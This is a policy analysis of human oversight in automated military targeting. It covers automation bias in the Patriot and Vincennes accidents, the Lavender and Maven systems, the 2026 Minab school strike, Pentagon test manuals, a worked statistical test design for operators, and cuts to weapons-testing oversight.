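The services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty, but it also told sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct reply from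 it. Distrust of the machine therefore did not necessarily make them slower to shoot. Because the manual dates from 1991, it is weak evidence of what the crew of the Vincennes had learned by 1988.

CSET rightly concludes that both approaches carry risks, but its account of the Vincennes goes too far in crediting Aegis with identifying the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis did correctly report the altitude, course and civilian identification code. Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied on this data alone might not have fired.

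A limit on automation bias would address the Patriot crews' excessive trust in their machine, but not the Vincennes crew's failure to trust its data enough. Testers would also have to plant false human reports, such as a colleague shouting that a climbing aircraft is descending, and see whether anyone checks the screen. They would need to repeat the tests whenever a service changed its default mode or its training, even if the software stayed the same.

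The comparison cannot show which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, on land and at sea, during operations against different enemies, and CSET does not calculate an accident rate for either system.

### How far to trust accident evidence

Two famous accidents are a tiny sample, and investigators knew how both had ended. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this obvious hindsight bias. Warnings written beforehand are better evidence. Hawley had cautioned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and the auditors who criticised the Aegis trials finished their interviews four months before the Vincennes fired. But few people hear about the warnings issued for systems that never fail.

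Accident inquiries rarely count the decisions that crews got right. In the month before the Vincennes accident, American ships in the Gulf force challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Records of those challenges could have shown how crews usually told airliners from military aircraft, but the investigation report gives little beyond the totals. The totals may also help explain why the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for a military aircraft, since most of the aircraft that ships challenged were military and crews had good reason to expect another.

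Some of the evidence is secret or missing. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and it says investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The published Vincennes report omits most of the rules for opening fire. Aegis kept detailed records of many consoles, but investigators could not recover what the captain and the two most senior officers beside him had displayed on theirs. A requirement to log what decision-makers look at would have helped fill this gap.

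First accounts can also be badly wrong. Crowe initially said the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and flying at over 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's team found all three statements were false. Investigators may miss causes they aren't looking for. Ding notes that the 153-page Vincennes report refers to the captain over 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

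### The lives that automation saves

The war in which Patriot killed three allied airmen also offers some evidence for automated air defence. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, one of Patriot's sharpest critics, agrees that a person who had to approve every shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

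Tighter human control can also leave people undefended. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. An incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. Hawley writes that the order effectively removed Patriot from combat and that, luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

This is a good argument for having an automatic mode, but not for using it by default when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The successes also don't show that Patriot had to endanger friendly aircraft to achieve them. Better identification equipment, for example, might have saved the Tornado without delaying a shot at a real missile. A fair test would again need two limits, one on friendly aircraft shot down and one on enemy missiles missed. A test that counted only friendly aircraft shot down would not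 have detected the failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, when a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

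## What is known about operators of deployed systems

Most targeting systems are never involved in a well-known accident, and armies publish very little about how their operators normally behave. Researchers and journalists have had to rely on open sources, anonymous officers and leaks from unpublished inquiries. Records made at the time would be the best evidence, followed by officers' accounts of their own work and then officials' accounts of other people's work.

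### Operators of air defences

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems and looked closely at four whose crews had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Patriot and the Vincennes, these cases included Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

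They argue that decades of automation have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This description fits the Patriot crews, who experienced long periods of boredom and moments of sudden panic.

According to Bode and Watts, states have also come to accept this small role as "appropriate" without openly deciding to. Directive 3000.09 uses the same word. If Bode and Watts are right, a reviewer applying the directive might approve a new weapon because its operator has as much to do as a Patriot operator, and so adopt a standard that failed in 2003.

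The study is strong evidence that operators can end up with too little to do and too little time to do it, but weaker evidence that their control is usually meaningless. A catalogue of features describes what the machines can do, but the Army and Navy used similar features very differently. The four detailed cases, like the accident inquiries, can't show how often crews catch the software's mistakes.

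Bode and Watts want a treaty to require three things of operators, besides the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation sufficiently and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them. A tester could examine operators' understanding of the system with questions and their scrutiny of its decisions with seeded errors. Bode and Watts also warn that training, though necessary, won't solve the problem by itself.

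Both researchers have since looked at other systems. In *Written Evidence* to the British Parliament, Watts urged the government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in widespread use, and announced a study with Bode of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed what was publicly known about targeting software in the United States, Ukraine and Israel in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. They acknowledge that outsiders can rarely tell exactly what role the software played in a particular attack, and describe their findings as indicative of trends. They also question the word "support", because the software may weaken people's role in a decision.

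Targeting decision-support systems only recommend targets, so most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude them, as a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog explains. But SIPRI (2025) found that both kinds of system affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. The reporters interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand knowledge of the system, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence.

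The best-known figure from this reporting is that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. In the extract published as Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source gave this as the time they personally spent, just to make sure that the target was male. Truthdig's summary presented it as the typical time for personnel in general. It may have been typical, but one person's estimate from memory isn't enough to establish that.

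The checks also reportedly declined over time. An officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that officers at first made sure "the machine didn't get confused" but later came to rely on it. We would expect this from the laboratory research on highly accurate aids. The officers are good witnesses to their own habits, although people who choose to speak to journalists may be unusually troubled by what they did.

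Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites a person who had the same name as a Hamas member and another who had inherited a phone number. The accounts don't include the share of these errors that officers caught, but the kind of check they made suggests it was small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex, and does so perfectly, will stop those 10 and approve the other 90, even if they spend two minutes on each check.

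According to the Inquirer's opinion column, the Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the software's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. The military has access to the records, but it also has an interest in the answer. Its statement doesn't contradict the officers' account, because someone who approves a strike after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. Records of what officers opened and how many nominations they rejected would be much better evidence for either side.

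The 20 seconds also weren't a time limit of the kind a ship's crew faces. Checking 30,000 names, for example, would take about 167 hours at 20 seconds each and 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty officers could complete the longer checks in five 40-hour weeks. Commanders may have only a short time to strike once they locate someone, but officers can check whether that person belongs to an armed group well before then.

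### What happened before the 20 seconds

A short review is evidence of poor judgement only if we know what work came before it. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war, Israel had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. An officer giving final approval after that assessment might reasonably take 20 seconds to confirm that nothing had changed. If the only earlier step was the software's nomination, those 20 seconds would be almost the entire human contribution, but a log of the last click would be identical.

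In the Lavender reporting, the lack of earlier checks is more worrying than the few seconds spent on the final review. If the officers are right that nobody had to examine the raw intelligence, then the final review, which consisted of checking the target's sex, was the main chance to catch an error.

Earlier work also has to be independent to be worth much. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of wrong targets get past all three, or about 3 of the 50 in the running example. But if all three rely on the same outdated record, they may all miss its errors, however long they spend.

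### Maven and the Iran campaign

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven lets military personnel plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

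That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. This rate doesn't give the time spent reviewing each target, because many teams can work at once and analysts may have prepared some targets years earlier. The commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Cooper was in a position to know the procedure, but his statement doesn't cover how long those decisions took or how often people rejected a target.

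Accounts of what the AI did also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A tester would need to know which account is right, because an operator judging a finished nomination has a different task from an analyst who must still establish what is at a point of interest.

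### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the two by 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. These images are the firmest evidence in the case because anyone can check them.

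The evidence about the decision is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed officials. News reports of a preliminary military inquiry, summarised by Just Security, attribute the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected. Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

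In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, CNN's sources describe a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the warnings appeared inside the platform that staff use to develop targets. Both accounts could be true, because the analyst's note concerned this building and apparently went unread, while the commanders overrode warnings about the age of the records.

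### Did AI contribute?

Investigators have not publicly established what part AI played. The New York Times reported in March that they examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Unnamed sources told Semafor that month that people, not AI, were to blame. The sources may well be right about the origin of the error, since the outdated label seems to predate the campaign by years. But software could also have contributed by presenting the old label as current, or by producing targets faster than people could check them.

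By July there was still no final accounting of the Minab strike, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human probably made the final decision, though this was not first-hand testimony.

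Even if Petraeus is right, a human decision would have been a weak safeguard here. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the target was military. They could have spent 20 minutes on the file, understood it and still approved the strike. They might also have scored full marks on a test that measured only how well they judged the evidence on the screen.

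The age of the evidence for a target is easy to measure. An engineer could require an image taken in the previous 30 days (an invented figure) before anyone approves a strike on a building, and require the system to record the name of anyone who waives the rule. A test team could then plant target files with ten-year-old images and count how many reviewers ask for a new one.

Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old and new images of thousands of sites might well have detected the playground, but it would need the same tests for automation bias as any other aid.

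### The September hearing

Witnesses at a US congressional hearing on military AI warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held the hearing on 16 September 2026, with five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

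The experiments on automation bias support this warning, and so does Lavender if the officers' accounts are accurate. Minab supports it less directly, because approval can fail there without any AI involvement. The warning also does not specify what would be enough.

The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a July House bill from Representative Beyer's office, would require the military to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force with an autonomous weapon. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target using a secondary source. An auditor could check whether someone had done this more easily than whether they had exercised judgement. But the second source would need to be independent, since one that copied the old record of Minab would also have described the school as a naval building.

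### What a useful log would contain

When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A log must therefore first record which software handled a target and what that software contributed. The Senate's draft would require records of how a weapon selects targets, but investigators also need records of what people did.

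| Entry in the log | Question it could answer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from display to decision, for every reviewer | Did Lavender's reviewers usually take about 20 seconds? | The reviewer may have been doing something else |
| Each item opened, with the date of the evidence | Did anyone at Minab open a recent image? | Opening an image isn't the same as studying it |
| Each warning, and who dismissed it | Who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence? | If nearly every file has a warning, dismissing one reveals little |
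| Earlier reviews and their sources | Did anyone check the target independently? | Several reviews may depend on one old record |
| Rejections, with reasons | Did reviewers ever stop a nomination? | The rate depends on how often the software is wrong |
| Errors confirmed later | How many wrong targets did reviewers approve? | Nobody may discover some of the errors |

The last entry is the hardest to obtain, and without it nobody can calculate d′. The battle damage assessment that military analysts normally carry out after a strike could help, because its third stage reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July leaders had not ordered this stage for Minab. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

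Investigating only known disasters would give a biased error rate, because it would omit mistakes nobody noticed and correct targets that reviewers rejected. Auditors would have to check a random sample of approvals and rejections, using better information than the reviewers had and without knowing what the reviewers decided.

This takes a lot of work. Suppose an operator in the running example rejects 30 of the 50 wrong nominations and 28 of the right ones, leaving 942 approvals, of which 20 are wrong. The auditors check all 58 rejections and a random 300 of the approvals. On average they will find about six wrong approvals, but they could easily find from two to ten. The operator catches 60% of the errors, but the auditors would estimate 83% if they found two wrong approvals and 49% if they found ten. They would need to combine many shifts to get a precise estimate, and even then it would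 apply only to similar targets and software.

Secrecy is another obstacle. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command "locked down" what it learned from interviews about Minab so only a handful of officers could see it, even though it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Logs restricted this way would be of little use to the people who design and test the next system. The military could share the range of review times, the share of reviews in which someone opened recent evidence, and the audited error rates without identifying any targets.

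## How weapons are tested and reviewed in practice

An American weapon normally goes through developmental tests, operational tests and a legal review before troops use it. In developmental tests, engineers check the design against its specification, usually in controlled conditions. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the whole system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it is good enough for combat. In the legal review, called a weapons review, lawyers check that troops can use the weapon lawfully.

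In the running example, a developmental test might run the software on 10,000 images and find that it mislabels 5% of them. The number of those mistakes that would lead to an attack depends on the operator, so only a test with real crews can measure it.

### What the test manuals ask about operators

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Department of Defense's main rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to evaluate how people and the system work together, and several of its measures concern the operator.

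| What testers must evaluate | What they could record in the running example |
|---|---|
| How quickly the system responds to the user | Seconds from a click to a new image |
| How much work the system can handle | Nominations per hour |
| How well the user can predict and interpret its actions | How often the operator correctly guesses the label before seeing it |
| Whether there is confidence between the user and the system | Answers to a questionnaire about trust |
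| Whether the user recognises and reacts to unexpected behaviour | Share of seeded errors that the operator stops |

The manual gives no pass mark for any of these. It also gives two familiar terms unexpected meanings, using "response time" for the machine's response time and "workload" for the amount of work the system can handle. Another clause counts the human as part of the system, so a strict tester could include the operator's workload, but a lenient one could report both figures without timing any of the operator's decisions.

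The measure of confidence has the same weakness as any rating of trust, because an operator who believes everything would score well. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, uses a better term, "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) likewise separates trustworthiness, a property of the technology, from the trust people develop in it.

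The last measure in the table comes closest to measuring judgement, because the manual says the user's reaction should prevent unintended outcomes. A tester could reasonably take this as a requirement to seed errors and count how many the operator catches. But the manual does not specify how many errors to seed or how many the operator may miss.

Programme officials, not the manual, set the performance an AI model must reach, and they do so when they write its requirements. Testers judge whether the test itself is adequate, for example by comparing the test images with the developers' training images. When a weapon falls under Directive 3000.09, its test plans must also satisfy the directive, so testers must still apply the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

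Researchers have worked on such measures for years. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) offered categories of metrics for machines designed to partner with people, and noted that such teams had never gone through test and evaluation. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) still found that testers had concentrated on the technology and not on how it is integrated with its operators. The Pentagon's AI office has published a framework for planning tests of human-system integration, and NATO's HFM-322 workshop on meaningful human control made metrics one of its themes.

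Under its ASIMOV programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired contractors in late 2024 to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. These benchmarks could help decide where a weapon may operate, but a high score would not show that the person supervising the weapon was paying attention.

The 2024 manual also leaves a large gap because it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples. It would probably cover the image classifier in the running example, but it would not cover the language model that news organisations reported was inside the Maven targeting system.

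### What the lawyers check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for one review before formal development and another before fielding.

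Lawyers ask, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For an older weapon, such as a rifle, the answer depends mostly on how the weapon performs. If software selects targets and an operator must approve each one, the answer also depends on how often the operator catches the software's mistakes. A lawyer who treats the approval step as a safeguard is assuming that the operator will catch enough mistakes, and a test can confirm or refute that assumption.

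Test results could therefore make the review much better informed, but only if testers report the conditions too. If the result is "operators stopped 90% of wrong nominations", the lawyer also needs to know that the targets were vehicles in open country, that the operators were in the seventh hour of a shift, and which version of the software they used. A result from those conditions would give little support for using the same system to nominate people in a city.

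The lawyer would still have to decide how many mistakes are too many, because no treaty sets a permitted miss rate. Even a weapon that meets its specification can be used unlawfully in a particular attack. It is also open to argument whether software that only proposes targets is a weapon and so needs a review. A state could avoid that argument by reviewing the software together with the missiles it is used with.

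### How many errors must an operator catch?

Suppose that the military wants the operator in the running example to miss fewer than 5% of the wrong nominations. Catching 20 out of 20 would look impressive, but an operator who really misses 5% has a 36% chance of doing that by luck. If $m$ is the true miss rate and $n$ the number of wrong nominations, the chance of catching all of them is

$$(1 - m)^n$$

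If an operator has a 5% chance of missing each seeded error, independently of the others, the chance of catching them all first falls below 5% at 59 errors, where it is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.85%. A tester who sees no misses in 59 seeded errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. An operator with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

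At the software's natural error rate of 5%, 59 wrong nominations would turn up in about 59/0.05 = 1,180 nominations. Reviewing all 1,180 at 28.8 seconds each would take about nine and a half hours, slightly more than one shift.

Requiring a perfect score can fail good operators. An operator who misses only 1% of errors would fail this test 45% of the time. Allowing a few misses is fairer, but the test must then include more errors to reach the same confidence.

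| Misses allowed | Wrong nominations needed | Total nominations at a 5% error rate | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 55% | 87% |

The automation bias limit in the running example allows 5 misses in 50, or 10%. It looks much looser given that an operator who really misses 15% of errors would still meet it about 22% of the time.

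The calculation assumes that each error is an independent trial, which is often untrue. If testers show all 59 errors to one operator, they learn very little about the rest of the unit. If one operator in ten approves everything, a test of a single randomly chosen operator has a 90% chance of missing the problem, no matter how many errors it includes. By the same calculation as for errors, testers need 59 randomly chosen operators, all of whom pass, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of operators would fail.

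### Planted errors make operators more alert

Testers could save time by making half of the nominations wrong. The operator would then see 59 errors in 118 nominations in under an hour. But wrong nominations would appear about every minute instead of every ten, and the operator would soon expect them.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this could inflate the score. If the operator from the earlier calculations, with a d′ of 2.1, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best strategy catches 19 out of 50 wrong nominations when 5% of all nominations are wrong. When half are wrong, the same operator should become far more suspicious and catch 43 out of 50. A weapons programme that tested only with the second mixture would report a catch rate of 86% but get 38% in service.

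A limit on mistaken rejections would help expose this, because the same change in strategy raises the share of correct nominations that the operator rejects from under 1% to about 14%. Real operators may adjust less than the theory predicts. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some operators will get bored when errors are rare.

A sensible compromise is to include many wrong nominations when comparing two screen designs, because both groups of operators will be equally alert, and to use the natural error rate in the final test. Testers should not tell operators how many nominations are wrong, or reveal after each decision whether it was right.

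Operators will still know they are being tested. The crews in the early Aegis trials could work out roughly when the mock attacks would come. One remedy is to plant errors on unannounced days during months of ordinary exercises. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, so screeners don't know which threats are real.

Copying this in combat would be dangerous. When a screener stops a bag because of a fictional knife, a supervisor can clear it up in seconds, but a missile could hit a real lorry if an operator approves a planted target and the block between the test and the weapon fails.

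### Software updates

A test result from one version of the software may not apply to the next, so the 2024 manual requires a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, with criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must also track changes to the models and data, and support returning to an earlier version if problems appear.

The manual also calls for as much test automation as possible. This works well for the software, which can process 10,000 images overnight. But testers can't automate the operator, so every repeat of the human test takes people away from other work. The human test also takes longer as the software improves, because wrong nominations become rarer and operators must review more nominations to encounter enough of them.

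An update that makes the software more accurate still needs the human test, because it can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for operators to spot. Suppose the old version wrongly nominates 50 targets in every 1,000, mostly buses, and operators catch 90% of these errors, so 5 get through. The new version makes only 25 errors per 1,000, but they are lorries with pipes on the roof, and operators catch 40% of them, so 15 get through.

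Automated tests can help decide when operators need to be tested again. Testers could run the old and new versions of the system on the same images and compare their mistakes. If the new version makes only mistakes that the old one also made, a small test with operators may be enough. If its mistakes involve different objects, or if the screen has changed, operators should repeat the full test with new images, because they may remember the original images.

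### Enemies who adapt

The figure of 59 applies only to errors like those in the test, and an enemy has reason to look for others. After a few weeks of strikes, the enemy may learn that the software recognises rocket launchers by their tubes, then cover real launchers with tarpaulins and put pipes on farm vehicles as decoys.

The manual partly addresses this. Testers must hold back an independent data set that the developers never see, and it must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Survivability tests must include attempts to fool the AI, for instance by corrupting its training data. These provisions are designed mainly to find weaknesses in the software. Crews need to be tested this way too, because a decoy that fools the software may also fool the person looking at the same image.

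Testers could give an opposing team the results of an early trial and let it disguise vehicles accordingly. They should report the results for disguised vehicles separately. If operators catch all 50 ordinary errors but only 4 of 10 errors caused by disguises, the combined catch rate is 90%, which hides the 40% rate most relevant to a war. The opposing team won't anticipate every trick, so the confidence that testers calculate applies only to known kinds of deception.

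### A specimen set of requirements

The following requirements apply these points to the running example. They assume that an approval launches the missile described in the earlier draft requirement, which set a 10-second limit for diverting it. Engineers would have to change many of the numbers for a different system.

> 1. Conditions: Fifty-nine trained operators, chosen at random from the units that will use the system, shall each work one eight-hour shift on the real screen while doing their usual other duties. Each shall review 700 nominations they have not seen before. Thirty-five of the 700 shall be wrong, including 10 that show vehicles disguised by an opposing team.
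> 2. Time: Operators shall have at least 25 seconds for each nomination. No operator shall be busy for more than 70% of the shift.
> 3. Error detection: Together, the operators shall approve no more than 206 of the 2,065 wrong nominations, and no more than 59 of the 590 disguised vehicles. They shall reject no more than 1,177 of the 39,235 right nominations. No operator shall approve more than 7 wrong ones.
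> 4. Explanation: Twenty other operators shall do the same work without the software's explanations. The first group's miss rate shall be at least 5 percentage points lower than theirs.
> 5. Stopping the weapon: At unannounced times, each of the 59 operators shall supervise six simulated attacks with the longest signal delay expected in use. In three of them, a bus shall enter the target area 4 seconds after launch. The missile shall begin to divert within 10 seconds of the bus's entry in at least 174 of the 177 attacks with a bus. Operators shall abort no more than 8 of the 177 attacks without a bus.
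> 6. Changes: After any change to the AI model or the screen, operators shall repeat the tests for requirements 2 to 4. After any change to the screen, the data link or the missile, they shall repeat the test for requirement 5.

The thresholds have very different foundations.

| Threshold | Basis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Busy for at most 70% of the shift | Evidence | Performance declined seriously above this level in a simulation with Navy personnel |
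| 10 seconds to divert the missile | Physics | Follows from the flight time and the last safe moment to divert |
| 25 seconds for each nomination | Placeholder | A pilot trial should find how long good decisions take |
| 700 nominations in a shift | Calculation | At 25 seconds each, leaves about 44 minutes for other duties within the 70% limit |
| 10% of wrong nominations approved | Policy choice | Depends on how much harm is acceptable |
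| 3% of right nominations rejected | Policy choice | Depends on the cost of letting real launchers go |
| 7 misses by any one operator | Policy choice | Sets the worst acceptable individual performance |
| 59 operators; 3 late diversions in 177 | Policy choice, then calculation | Officials choose 95% confidence in a failure rate below 5%, and the numbers follow |
| Improvement of 5 percentage points | Policy choice | Sets how much an explanation must help to justify the time spent reading it |
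| 8 needless aborts in 177 | Policy choice | Accepts that some caution will waste missiles |

Only the 70% limit rests on an experiment with human operators. The other limits are policy choices, but evidence can still show whether they are realistic. The West Point cadets' rate of 8.3% suggests that a 10% limit on approving wrong nominations isn't absurd, although their task was different. Meeting both error limits would take a d′ of about 3.2, far above what the physicians with AI explanations achieved, so many systems would probably fail. Designers might have to restrict those systems to targets that are easier to recognise.

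Officials should also convert the percentages into numbers of attacks before they sign. A system that barely passes would let through an average of 3.5 wrong targets per operator per shift, or 35 a day with ten operators on duty. A general who finds 10% tolerable might not accept 35 attacks a day on vegetable lorries, and could demand better software, a second independent check or a much lower limit.

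Requirement 5 replaces an earlier draft for the same missile that accepted 57 successes in 60 attempts, a result consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. With no more than 3 failures in 177 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, again assuming the attempts are independent.

As in the earlier draft, designers could drop the explanations if operators miss so few errors without them that no explanation could pass requirement 4. For a weapon that chooses its targets without approval, the simulated missions for commanders described earlier would replace requirement 3.

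### Who would run the tests?

The specimen test requires 79 operators to work one shift each, or 632 hours in total, which is little for a major weapon. It is harder to find experts who can design the test and are free to report a failure.

The armed services' own test organisations plan and run operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the 2024 manual, oversees the most important programmes from outside the services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting number as 126 and reports that the order ended the office's contractor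 support within seven days.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office oversees a particularly small share of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which might include quickly developed drones and targeting software. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, Military Times reported. Its staff warned that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid tests required by law.

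The administration then proposed to cut funding for operational testing by two-thirds. The Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) requested $112.4 million, compared with $336.1 million enacted for 2026. Hegseth had argued that the office's reorganisation would remove redundant work and speed up the delivery of weapons.

Capaccio, in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, reported in January 2026 that negotiators from both chambers had already resisted the cuts by agreeing on about $18 million more than the White House wanted for that year. They had also criticised the staff cuts in a non-binding statement. For 2027, however, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9495* (2026), a spending bill that came out of committee in June, would provide $127.4 million, which restores $15 million but leaves a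 cut of 62%. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its own bill, so the two chambers had not settled the final figure.

Congress may also change who oversees the testing of autonomous weapons. Under the Senate's authorisation bill, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *S. 4784*, the commander of a possible new command called RASCOM would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited numbers of prototypes. Concentrating expertise might improve testing, but a commander who has chosen a prototype has a reason to want it to pass.

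Outsiders will find it harder to check the results. In August 2026 the test office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation.

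## Objections from arms-control scholars and lawyers

The specimen test for the running example would not satisfy many of the scholars and lawyers who study these weapons. Some object to bad metrics, such as a minimum decision time that operators can meet while answering chat messages, and engineers can respond with a better test. Others object to measurement itself. We can tell the two kinds of objection apart by imagining a test with many realistic errors and many tired operators, and asking whether the objection would still hold.

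### Can a score capture judgement?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, however accurate they are. Asaro separates the moral question of whether machines should make these decisions from the empirical question of whether they could do so with acceptably few mistakes.

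The argument rests on the law of war's rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Asaro points out that neither a life nor a military objective has a fixed value, and that commanders partly set those values by making the judgement. The law therefore gives commanders a duty to consider the lives that would be lost, and a machine that reached the same decisions without considering them would not fulfil that duty. Asaro compares this to a trial, where defendants have a right to question whether a rule fits their case and to appeal to human reason. They would lose that right if a computer decided the verdict, even if it was usually correct.

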